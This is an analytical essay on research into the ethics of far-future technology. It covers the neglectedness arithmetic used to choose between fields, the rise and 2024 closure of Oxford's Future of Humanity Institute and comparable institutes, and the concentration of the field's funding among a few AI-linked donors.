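A common assumption is that total good grows with the logarithm of effort. For example, a field might have ten problems that take a year of work each, ten that take ten years each, ten that take a hundred, and ten that take a thousand. If researchers start with the easiest, each batch of ten problems takes ten times as much work as the last.

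If R is the amount of effort and k measures how much good the field does as it grows, then

total good = k ln R.

Doubling the effort adds k ln 2, or about 0.69k, whether the field grows from 10 people to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. In a field of R people, one more worker adds roughly k/R, the slope of the curve. That is k/1,100 in a field of 1,100 people and k/110,000 in a field of 110,000, which is a hundred times less if k is the same.

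This is the reasoning for using neglectedness to guide where people should work. The approach is attractive because R is easier to estimate than k. A career adviser can count staff in a week, but working out how much good a theory of digital rights would do might take a lifetime.

The argument needs only a rough headcount when it compares fields of very different sizes. If AI safety has 1,000 people rather than 4,000, adding one more person is four times as valuable, but that difference matters little in a comparison with a field a hundred times larger. The same uncertainty matters much more in a comparison between AI safety and the ethics of far-future technology.

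### When the formula misleads

Two fields rarely have the same k. Hardly anybody works on perpetual motion machines, so R is tiny, but the machines are impossible, so k is zero and one more inventor adds nothing. Human extinction has a larger k than zinc oxalate, because a breakthrough on extinction might save everyone, while one on zinc oxalate would benefit only a few chemists. If one field is a hundredth the size of another, its next worker does more good only if its k is more than a hundredth of the other's.

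Smallness may itself be evidence that k is low, because researchers leave subjects in which they make no progress. Take two fields, one with 100 people and the other with 1,000, and suppose k is 1,000 in each. One more worker adds 10 units to the small field and 1 to the large one. But suppose we don't know why the first field is small. There is a 20 per cent chance that people have simply overlooked it, in which case k really is 1,000, and an 80 per cent chance that most of those who tried it got stuck, in which case k is 10. Then

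expected k = 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 10 = 208,

so one more worker adds about 2.1 units. The small field is still the better choice, but the advantage has fallen from tenfold to twofold.

80,000 Hours sees signs of both explanations in the case of digital minds. It thinks some questions have received so little attention that progress should be possible, but notes that others depend on problems in the philosophy of mind that have resisted decades of work. The distinction matters for anyone choosing a topic, because many people have tried and failed to explain how consciousness arises, while few have tried to design a voting system for minds that can copy themselves.

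Philosophy of mind also raises the problem of what to count as R. R is a few dozen if it covers only people who call their subject digital minds, but it is in the thousands if it covers everyone who has worked on consciousness, and one more researcher then looks far less valuable. Past work should count too, because the problems it solved don't need solving again. A new label can make an old subject look neglected, and the critics in *Endgame Philosophy* were making a similar point about extinction. It is probably best to count work on the particular question, plus the share of neighbouring work that helps to answer it.

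Comparisons with very large fields can also mislead by counting people who don't do research. Qureshi contrasts the few thousand people working on AI with the far larger number working on climate change. Britain alone had an estimated 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023, about 630 times the whole 2025 count for AI safety. But most of those workers insulate houses, run wind farms or process waste, rather than do research. Twice as many installers can insulate about twice as many houses, so a logarithm describes this sort of work badly. The formula makes one more installer look almost worthless, when she would do nearly as much good as the last one. A fairer comparison would be with climate scientists and the engineers who design new equipment.

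At the other extreme, the logarithm fails for very small fields. As R approaches zero, k/R grows without limit, so the first person to study any question would do more good than everybody else in the world. We can fix this by assuming that each field starts with useful knowledge from elsewhere, equivalent to the work of c people. The next worker then adds k/(c + R). If c is 50, she adds k/50 to an empty field, k/180 to a field of 130 people and k/1,150 to a field of 1,100. She now adds 6.4 times as much to the field of 130 as to the field of 1,100, down from 8.5 times, and less than four times as much to an empty field as to the field of 130.

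Some fields may also need a minimum number of researchers before any of them can make much progress. Researchers need colleagues who can spot their mistakes, journals that will send their papers to competent referees, and jobs for the students they train. Jehn and colleagues found that no single journal covers all research on global catastrophic risk, and they recommend new conferences and perhaps new journals to bring the field together. For decades, people working on the moral standing of AI did not know of one another, and this held back their work. Adding more researchers might have helped only if they had also met.

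Suppose a field produces nothing of use until it has 30 people. The tenth person's own research adds nothing, but she may still do good if her joining makes the rest more likely to follow. If reaching 30 is worth 500 units, and she raises the chance of it by two percentage points, her joining is worth 10 units. By this reasoning, a foundation that can hire 30 people at once should be more willing to enter an empty field than one person choosing a career. But thresholds vary a lot between problems. The Apollo programme needed about 400,000 people, whereas Newton worked out the law of gravitation more or less alone.

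A field can also stop being neglected before a newcomer finishes training. According to the 2025 count, technical AI safety was growing by 21 per cent a year. At that rate, 600 people become about 1,900 in six years, so a student who starts a degree and a doctorate now would eventually add about a third as much as the formula gives for someone joining today. The growth rate is uncertain, as the revisions to the count showed, but it is clear enough that the field is growing. Current headcounts are therefore a better guide for someone who can start work this year than for someone who needs long training, unless the training is for a subject that is growing more slowly.

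More researchers may not mean more research on the neglected questions. Bostrom warned that new money for existential risk might go mostly to the minor dangers, which established disciplines can study with familiar methods, rather than to harder subjects such as superintelligence. The ethics of far-future technology could grow in the same way. For example, a hundred new papers on whether chatbots are conscious would make the field larger without helping to settle how asteroids should be divided up.

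### Ethics or safety?

Many people entering the field have to decide whether to work on the ethical questions or on making AI safe. With 130 people working on the ethical questions and 1,100 on AI safety, the plain formula makes one more person on the ethical questions worth 8.5 times as much as one more on AI safety, if k is the same for both. The high estimate of 350 people on the ethical questions reduces the ratio to about 3. The low estimate of 55, combined with 3,000 people in AI safety, raises it to about 55.

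Forethought's guess of a 10- to 100-fold difference in neglectedness therefore looks a little high for AI, but not absurd. If its matching guess about lower tractability is right, that would cancel the advantage anyway. Even a factor of 55 is small compared with the uncertainty about k, since the optimist and the pessimist about research's lasting effects differed by a factor of 1.8 million.

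## What have dedicated research institutes added, and why have some closed?

A field of roughly 130 people can do more if some of them work in the same place. The philosophers and lawyers who spent decades writing about the moral standing of machines mostly didn't know of one another, and nobody was responsible for introducing them. Research institutes exist partly to connect such researchers.

Institutes can also protect people who ask unfashionable questions. A young lecturer who wants a permanent post needs papers in her own discipline's journals, and in 2005 few philosophy editors wanted one on how to treat a brain scanned into a computer. An institute can pay her salary for several years while she works on it. She can also work there with a neuroscientist who knows whether scanning would kill the patient and a programmer who knows what a copy would cost to run, because the moral question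 depends on both answers. Students who join them learn to work across disciplines that would normally train them separately.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) thought an institute should also stop working on a subject once others had taken it up. Sandberg, who worked there from 2006, compares FHI to a greenhouse. Its staff would pick a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract people to it, and then hand it on and move to another. An institute that does this well is always working on subjects that aren't yet respectable, which makes it hard for its staff to explain their purpose to a host university.

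### A three-year project

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million. It was then the largest gift in the university's history, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. A small part paid for FHI's first three years. Besides Bostrom, the director, the institute had three salaried researchers, who did not have to teach.

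Even with Martin's money, staff could not study whatever they liked. The European Union paid for the early project on human enhancement, and staff did the work they had promised while trying to keep time for the questions they cared about more. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its hiring panels, so candidates had to make sense to people who might have no interest in human extinction. In less than two years the institute produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters, but Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have served the grants more than the mission. Staff had to take on less relevant work because they lacked unrestricted money, and they feared that potential donors might then cite that work as a reason not to give.

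In a later bargain of this kind, the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI from 2013 to 2016 to study a risk created by the computer models that insurers use to estimate the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes. Most of the industry uses the same few models, so if one is wrong, many companies will be wrong at once, and a single disaster could ruin them together. The research was useful and had some connection to the institute's interest in how groups of experts make mistakes, but FHI was not founded to improve the insurance market. It eventually passed the subject to another institute in Oxford.

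| Period | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million | Starting and running the institute |
| 2012–2014 | The same school | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change |
| 2012–2014 | A private donor | £225,000 | A supplement to the school's grant |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9 million | Shared errors in insurance models |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 | Donations |
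| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | $1.8 million | Grants to FHI researchers |
| Mid-2010s | European Research Council | €2 million | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker | £1.6 million | General support |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | Expansion, with few restrictions |

The first five rows total about £4.4 million, or roughly £400,000 a year. FHI did much of its best-known work on that budget. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risks, but the chapter on AI kept growing and became *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller that did more than any other book to bring the dangers of advanced AI to public attention. The large grants came afterwards, partly because of the book. Sandberg concludes that long-term, flexible funding is worth more than a lot of funding, and FHI's own accounts support this.

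The 2018 grant was three times the total of those five rows, and the donation behind it was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. FHI used some of the money to train people. Its leaders had found that applicants for research posts were often too attached to a narrow topic, so they started a Research Scholars Programme that gave young researchers two years to explore and learn from one another. They also paid for doctoral students in law, engineering, medicine and zoology. Just before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff and was running out of office space.

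FHI hired most people on contracts of two or three years and offered an extension to only about 30 per cent of them. Sandberg defends this, arguing that because the university made dismissal almost impossible, short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates. But most of these recruits had to find another job within three years, so someone with a family and a mortgage might reasonably have preferred a less interesting but more secure lectureship.

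FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million. The faculty's small administrative staff could process only a limited number of appointments, and the university then stopped most appointments.

### From the freeze to the closure

In 2020 Oxford stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. Over the following years the university allowed a few exceptions after negotiation, but the institute could no longer replace the people it lost.

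The restrictions soon had consequences outside Oxford. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, had led a project to forecast the first wave of COVID-19, and he wanted to extend it to warn the whole world of a second. A donor offered to pay. The project needed software engineers from outside the university, and accepting the grant was so complicated that the expansion never happened.

In 2021 FHI's largest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, left Oxford and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the Research Scholars Programme, resigned that August. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership in his letter, but called him a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt hadn't sent it there. Bostrom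 thought it set the institute back by about a year. By June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and written out a racial slur. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. During those months he was forbidden to contact his colleagues. According to Ough, the university would not discuss FHI's future with them because that was a matter for the director.

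To save the institute, senior staff considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics department, leaving the university, or appointing a chief executive to manage it while Bostrom directed the research. None of these plans succeeded. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, according to FHI's closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*. Lewis Hammond, a researcher, learned of the closure the following March from a technician who had come for his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

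### Competing accounts of the cause

Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". As evidence, he cites a joke unit of measurement, the "Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At three minutes an email, this comes to about fifteen hours. *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, says Bostrom also complained of a "pressure to conform".

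Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. In the statement that Ough prints, the university says that "we regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research", and that it decided on the closure after doing so. It also acknowledges the institute's important contribution to an emerging field. Ough sent detailed questions and received the same statement. The only specific reason comes from Bostrom, who says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

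Sandberg admits that FHI also made mistakes. He says it put too little work into university politics, several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and kept the informal habits of a small group for too long after it had become a large one. The last point matches Cotton-Barratt's complaint.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joined as an administrator in 2011, is harsher. He accepts that Bostrom had to be stubborn to protect the institute's intellectual independence, but thinks he was also stubborn about many other things. When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived, FHI staff regarded the faculty's head administrator as a petty tyrant. He started meeting the administrator monthly, and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed a procedure or told the right person beforehand. The administrator later worked on a bank holiday to help sort out a visa problem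 for a researcher's wife. Many of the faculty's grievances were small, but each involved extra work for someone who had no part in FHI's research. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments, and once the faculty had to keep paying for a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled.

Ough's is the fullest outside account, and he interviewed people who blamed each side. But most of his interviewees worked at FHI, and the faculty's chair declined to be interviewed, so we know much more about what FHI's staff thought of the faculty than about what the faculty thought of them. Ough also discloses that the magazine that published his account receives money from FHI's largest donor.

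The email cannot have caused the freeze, because the freeze began more than two years before the email became public. A contributor to the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, who was consulted before the controversy in a review of the institute's place in Oxford, recalls that relations were already "highly dysfunctional". The university told Bostrom that the email had nothing to do with the closure, though the email may have made people less willing to rescue him. Lack of money cannot be the reason either, since FHI had millions of pounds it wasn't allowed to spend. The pandemic might explain a pause in hiring in 2020, but not one that lasted three years.

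The best comparison is with Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in 2018. GPI belonged to the same faculty as FHI, later worked in the same building, and took money from some of the same donors, but it kept hiring while FHI could not. So Oxford had no general objection to research on the distant future. Unlike FHI's staff, GPI's staff got on with the faculty and wrote papers that philosophers and economists recognised as work in their own fields. These differences could explain why GPI was treated better, but we cannot tell from this comparison which mattered more.

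According to Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, the second difference was that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals that other academics would cite, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Some outsiders sympathised with the faculty. One reader in the online discussion thought that FHI had blurred the line between inquiry and activism, citing its proposal for a British institute for biological security. Another replied that social scientists publish policy proposals all the time, often far more controversial ones.

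FHI's growth probably turned these disagreements into a crisis. According to Ough, it became larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more people from other disciplines than philosophers. An office used to replacing a specialist in ancient philosophy every few decades had to hire biologists and programmers at short notice. Good relations might have given FHI enough patience to survive this, or enough time to find another home, but it had neither when the university reviewed its position. At a pub gathering that former staff call the institute's wake, Toby Ord said that its closure had been "overdetermined", and the evidence supports him.

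### How much credit FHI deserves

FHI's researchers gave names to several problems that people now recognise. One is the "unilateralist's curse", which affects any decision that a single member of a group can take for everyone. Suppose twenty companies could each launch a probe that copies itself across the galaxy, and that doing so would be a disaster. Each company studies the question carefully and has only a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it should go ahead. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them launches is

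1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

If a launch needed majority agreement, the chance would be about one in two billion. The danger comes from the number of companies that can act alone, even though none of them is reckless or selfish. The remedy is for them to agree on a rule or create a body that decides for all of them. The same reasoning applies to publishing instructions for a dangerous virus, which FHI's researchers studied under the name "information hazards".

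Other work was closer to ethics. Carl Shulman and Bostrom asked what would follow if some digital minds became "super-beneficiaries", able to turn resources into happiness much more efficiently than people can. If a unit of electricity produced a thousand times as much happiness in such a mind as in a human being, someone trying to maximise total happiness would have to give the mind nearly all the electricity. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", in which AI companies would promise to share any extraordinary profits with the rest of humanity. Companies can agree to this more easily before they know which of them will earn those profits.

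FHI's influence is easiest to trace through people and organisations. GovAI grew directly out of it. In 2012 Ó hÉigeartaigh became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A group blog that FHI started in 2006 led to LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. Katja Grace and her colleagues began surveying AI researchers, and this work became the organisation AI Impacts. Jan Leike spent time at FHI before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies use to train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers.

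The last example shows why credit is hard to assign. Leike's talent would presumably have found an outlet without FHI, and he did that work after he left. Sandberg himself says that FHI was often not the only early actor, and that many of its associates elsewhere did most of the work to build these fields. He thinks one of its key roles was giving them a stable place to meet.

The fairest measure of an institute's effect is probably how much sooner its field developed because of it. Suppose the field of AI governance grows by 21 per cent a year, the estimated rate for technical work on AI safety. If FHI brought the field forward by three years, the field is now 1.21³ ≈ 1.77 times as large as it would otherwise have been. Of the 500 or so people who did non-technical work on AI safety in 2025, about 220 would be there because of FHI. A head start of one year would account for roughly 90 of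 them, and one of ten years for about 425. These figures assume that the field would have grown at the same rate without FHI. Nobody knows the true head start, but a year or two seems more likely than ten, since progress in AI would have forced governments to pay attention anyway.

The case for FHI's influence is stronger for digital minds, because far fewer people were working on them. In a field of a few dozen, a handful who met through one institute can make a large difference. Robert Long led a programme on digital minds in FHI's final years. He and Patrick Butlin later helped write both the checklist for consciousness in AI systems and *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, and Long now runs Eleos AI Research, a non-profit devoted to the subject. But FHI started the programme only when it could seldom hire, so digital minds, the subject closest to the ethics of far-future technology, benefited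 least from FHI's richest years.

FHI's effect on governments is much harder to judge. Its staff gave evidence to the British parliament and advised the United Nations. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* in a speech to the UN General Assembly, but the quotation doesn't show that the government did anything differently.

In 2026, FHI survives mainly through its former staff. Bostrom describes himself as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Ord works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which first funded FHI. Sandberg has joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Their research continues, but students can no longer drop in and hear them argue with one another, which several of them seem to miss most.

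### The two Cambridge centres

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. FHI staff thought of it as a sibling, and it studies some of the same dangers, but it has never depended on one person's vision as heavily as FHI did. When Ó hÉigeartaigh took charge of its daily work, it already had a board of senior professors, most of whom came from outside the field and disagreed with him about a good deal. He has described his own influence as one among many.

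A board like that makes a centre less daring, but it can also keep the centre open, because professors respected across a university can explain it to colleagues and defend it in committees. Some of FHI's admirers think the Cambridge centres conceded too much to academic fashion, and would rather have had FHI for nineteen years than a tamer institute for longer. Ó hÉigeartaigh disagrees, though he says the centres turned out quite different from what he would have built alone.

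The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016 with £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. FHI was a partner, along with groups at Imperial College London and Berkeley. The grant was smaller than FHI's from Open Philanthropy, but it gave the centre a decade to plan, with less pressure to hire forty people at once. The centre's interests range from the portrayal of AI in fiction to the intelligence of animals, which gives it supporters in many departments but leaves fewer people for any one question about the distant future.

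In 2023 Cambridge brought the two centres together with a third in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, which was designed for work across disciplines. Both have outlasted FHI and GPI. The Leverhulme Centre's original ten years of funding are now coming to an end, and its next funding will be the first real test of whether Cambridge's arrangement is more stable than Oxford's or has lasted longer only because its first grant did.

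### The institute that stayed close to its disciplines

GPI tried to make questions about the distant future respectable to other academics. Its researchers worked in philosophy, economics and, later, psychology, and submitted papers to the leading journals in each field. They ran twenty workshops and a summer programme for young researchers. They also trained people about to start doctorates in economics and placed them at universities such as MIT, Chicago and Stanford. If those students stay interested in the subject, GPI will have spread it more widely than it could have by hiring them.

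The best feature of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was that it employed people who disagreed with each other. Greaves, its first director, and MacAskill wrote the standard argument that the far future should dominate our decisions. While working there, Thorstad published the calculation that cuts Bostrom's hundred million lives to fifty. Tarsney, also on the staff, worked out how far uncertainty about lasting effects weakens the argument for prioritising the far future. An organisation that existed to promote a conclusion would have had little reason to fund the strongest objections to it. GPI also studied digital minds, and its website lists nine philosophy papers on them and several surveys of what experts and the public believe about feelings in machines.

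This care took time. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* circulated as a working paper in 2021 and appeared in a book in 2025. The delay did little harm, because anyone interested could read the working paper in the meantime, and its theoretical argument will be just as good or bad in thirty years. A similar delay would do more harm to a proposal about which rights to give AI systems if companies were going to settle the matter within two years.

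GPI closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. Its farewell notice describes its achievements and includes a hope that others will continue the research, but gives no reason for the closure. It was the second institute in its faculty to close within sixteen months. Oxford might have turned against the subject, or the university might equally have been reorganising, senior staff might have wanted to move on, or a grant might have run out. Without a statement from someone involved, GPI's closure is poor evidence for any theory about why such institutes fail.

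The case of the Global Priorities Institute shows that following academic norms is not enough to make an institute permanent. Its posts were also temporary. An undated advertisement, *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, offered a four-year contract with a salary between £41,526 and £49,553. That was longer than the two or three years FHI offered, but an economist with the right skills could earn several times as much elsewhere, and a university department might offer her a permanent job.

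### Leaving the university

Forethought is a small non-profit in Oxford that is not part of a university. Its researchers wrote several of the arguments about lock-in and the quality of the future, and one of them, Fin Moorhouse, had been a research scholar at FHI. Since early 2025 it has concentrated on how society should prepare for very advanced AI. It is still publishing in 2026 and is now probably the closest successor to FHI's work on macrostrategy.

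Forethought can hire a person in weeks and publish an essay as soon as its staff are satisfied. Readers then object online, sometimes within hours, and MacAskill has answered some of them at length. Their criticism is occasionally very good, but nobody can hold back an essay until the objections are dealt with, as a journal editor can. The readers who comment also mostly share the writers' general outlook. A specialist in constitutional law who thought the whole approach was mistaken might never hear of the essay. A hostile referee would be especially useful when Forethought's researchers multiply several guesses together, as they did to compare survival with flourishing.

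GovAI has followed a similar route. Sandberg says that it left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions, and it has since become one of the leading organisations in its field. It kept the reputation it had earned at a famous university, which a new non-profit would have lacked. Starting inside a university and leaving once the rules become unbearable may therefore be better than staying there or starting independently. FHI's staff hesitated to give up the Oxford name, and by the time they were ready to consider leaving, there was little left of the institute to move.

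A team inside an AI company can influence the company's decisions more directly than outside researchers can. Anthropic's model welfare researchers can run experiments on systems that outsiders can't inspect. Within months of announcing the programme, the company changed how its models end conversations, which no university centre could have done. The team continues in 2026, but the company can close it at any time, and its members would find it awkward to conclude that the company should stop selling its main product.

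In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Leike, the former FHI researcher, was one of its two leaders. He resigned the following May, saying that safety had taken second place to new products, and the company dissolved the team. It had lasted ten months, less than a quarter as long as FHI's slow decline under the freeze.

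| Form | Independence | Stability | Scholarly checking | Speed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI: a strong director inside one faculty | Free to choose topics, but not to hire | 19 years, the last few in decline | Journals for some work, colleagues for the rest | Quick to find topics, slow to use money | Closed in April 2024 |
| GPI: close to established disciplines | Constrained by what journals accept | 7 years | The strongest of the five | Slow | Closed in July 2025 |
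| The Cambridge centres: shared control across disciplines | Limited by boards and partners | More than ten years for the older one | Strong | Slow | Part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity |
| Forethought and GovAI: independent non-profits | Free of universities, dependent on donors | Lasts as long as donors are willing | Mostly informal | Fast | Active |
| Company teams | Low where findings threaten the business | Can end in a day | Hard for outsiders to repeat the tests | Fastest to affect a product | Anthropic's active, OpenAI's dissolved in 2024 |

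The right kind of institution depends on the question. Someone studying whether a copied mind is the same person as the original needs good critics more than speed, and a university is still the best place to find them. Someone drafting rules for asteroid mining before diplomats meet next year would do better at a non-profit. A test of whether a particular model suffers has to happen inside the company that built it, or with its permission, and ideally an outsider would then check the result.

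It also matters how many organisations could close for the same reason. Suppose two institutes each have a 50 per cent chance of closing within ten years. If the closures are independent, the chance of losing both is 25 per cent. If instead the institutes share a host or donor, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it withdraws and forces both to close, each can still have an overall 50 per cent chance of closing, but the chance of losing both rises to about 42 per cent. FHI and GPI shared a faculty, an office building and some of their funders. A foundation that wanted research on digital minds to survive until 2040 should probably fund two modest groups at different universities, with different partners, before funding one large one.

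## Who pays for the research, and whose values does it serve?

Most of the field's money comes from a few very rich people, several of whom invested early in AI. If one donor funds research groups at two universities, both groups could close when that donor stops paying. Critics think this dependence affects what researchers study as well as whether they keep their jobs.

### How concentrated the money is

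Nobody publishes spending figures for the ethics of far-future technology alone. The closest figures are for AI safety, which has many of the same donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, gives rough estimates for eleven funders, but it counts some of the money twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
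| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Rich donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
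| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | Nothing | $250 million |
| Six smaller funders | Various | $29 million | At least $50 million |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gave about 72 per cent of the 2025 total. Funding in 2025 was as concentrated as it would be with 1.8 equally large funders. The equivalent number for the 2026 forecasts is 2.6. Each number is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the funders' shares.

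The forecast for Coefficient Giving may be too high. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. If that giving stayed at $400 million and the other forecasts were right, the number would rise to 3.9, so the field may be becoming less dependent on one donor.

But the donors are less independent of one another than they appear in the table. Moskovitz, Tallinn, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic (under an earlier name) all invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The funders connected with them gave about 86 per cent of the 2025 total. Their priorities differ, and some of Tallinn's, such as speed limits and off-switches for AI, are unlikely to help his investment. Still, a collapse in Anthropic's value would make all of them poorer at once.

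Researchers who study digital minds have even fewer donors to approach. Only two of the eleven entries mention the subject. Longview runs a Digital Minds Fund, and Macroscopic supports work on AI welfare. A philosopher turned down by both could still apply to a university or a government research council, but would have to persuade people who may find the subject strange.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

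In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who had become a billionaire by running the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the Future Fund. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who thought it overconfident to rule out humanity surviving for a billion years, ran the fund, and MacAskill advised it. The fund listed among its interests the governance of space and ways for society to reflect on its values, which few large donors had ever offered to fund. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments.

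FTX had been using its customers' deposits to cover losses at Bankman-Fried's trading firm. When customers tried to withdraw their money, the exchange could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff and MacAskill had resigned the day before, warning that many promised grants would probably never be paid. Some recipients had already hired people or turned down other jobs.

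Grantees who had already been paid could also lose the money, because a bankruptcy court can recover recent gifts for the people a company owes. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to return about $27 million, roughly everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to longtermist work while it reassessed, so applicants who had lost one major donor had to wait for the other. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

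The fund's grants had gone to hundreds of projects, but all of them depended on the same exchange, so spreading the money across many recipients did not protect the field. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). But AI safety still relied heavily on one funder in 2025, when Coefficient gave nearly three-quarters of the listed money for that work.

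### Fortunes made from AI

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate of $3.7 billion for each of them, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. When the company listed on the stock market in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the pledge was worth $112 billion, fourteen times what Coefficient and its predecessor had directed since 2014. The shares fell below the listing price within a week, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

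Very little of this money has reached a charity. The founders' pledge is voluntary and they can revoke it, as Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a Public Benefit Fund. But people who work on global health and animal welfare also expect a share of all these gifts.

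A tiny part of such a fortune could fund all work on the ethics of far-future technology. If the field has 130 full-time workers, and each costs $150,000 a year, the annual cost is about $20 million. An endowment of $490 million, paying out 4 per cent a year, could cover that indefinitely and would take less than half of one per cent of the founders' pledge. One founder could become the field's main patron without cutting any other spending.

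This would create a conflict of interest. Suppose a philosopher concludes that AI systems can suffer, and that companies must give up a tenth of their revenue to treat them decently. A founder who is giving away 80 per cent of her shares has less personal reason to resist that conclusion, but the charities that will receive them also have a reason to resist it. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit from it themselves, but the non-profit will still have more to spend if the company does well.

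Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that organisations deal with this problem very differently. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and two other non-profits had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees. Holly Elmore, who runs a group campaigning for a pause in AI development, accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests. Nobody has shown that this was the reason, and a grant-maker could simply think her campaign was unlikely to work. (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

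The people making these fortunes also see the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that people should worry about wealth becoming so concentrated that it "will break society". His pledge partly responds to this worry, but giving money away doesn't spread power if the giver chooses what the recipients work on.

### The techno-utopian approach

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) is the best-known criticism of existential-risk research from within the field. Cremer and Kemp published a revised version as a book chapter (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). They think a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since Bostrom's early papers, and that it combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that it would be valuable to explore ways of living beyond the human, perhaps as enhanced or digital beings. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should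 maximise the total amount of well-being, whoever has it. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future can be the most important consideration in what we do now.

Together these beliefs imply that failing to develop advanced technology would be a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp imagine people living sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition, that future belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp reasonably suspect that most people would disagree.

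They say the most widely read publications adopt much of the approach, though not every publication that draws on it supports every part. They describe the approach as an ideal type, like "capitalism". This makes their description harder to refute, since a critic can blame the approach for a conclusion that a particular longtermist rejects. But the description fits Bostrom's early work well, and he defined the field's central term.

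Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the approach is unrepresentative is uneven. In one survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. But no moral theory has majority support among philosophers, so a field based on Kant's ethics would have the same problem. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men, but this shows who joined the association rather than who would accept its ideas. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept them, and they call for more surveys.

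### Definitions and power

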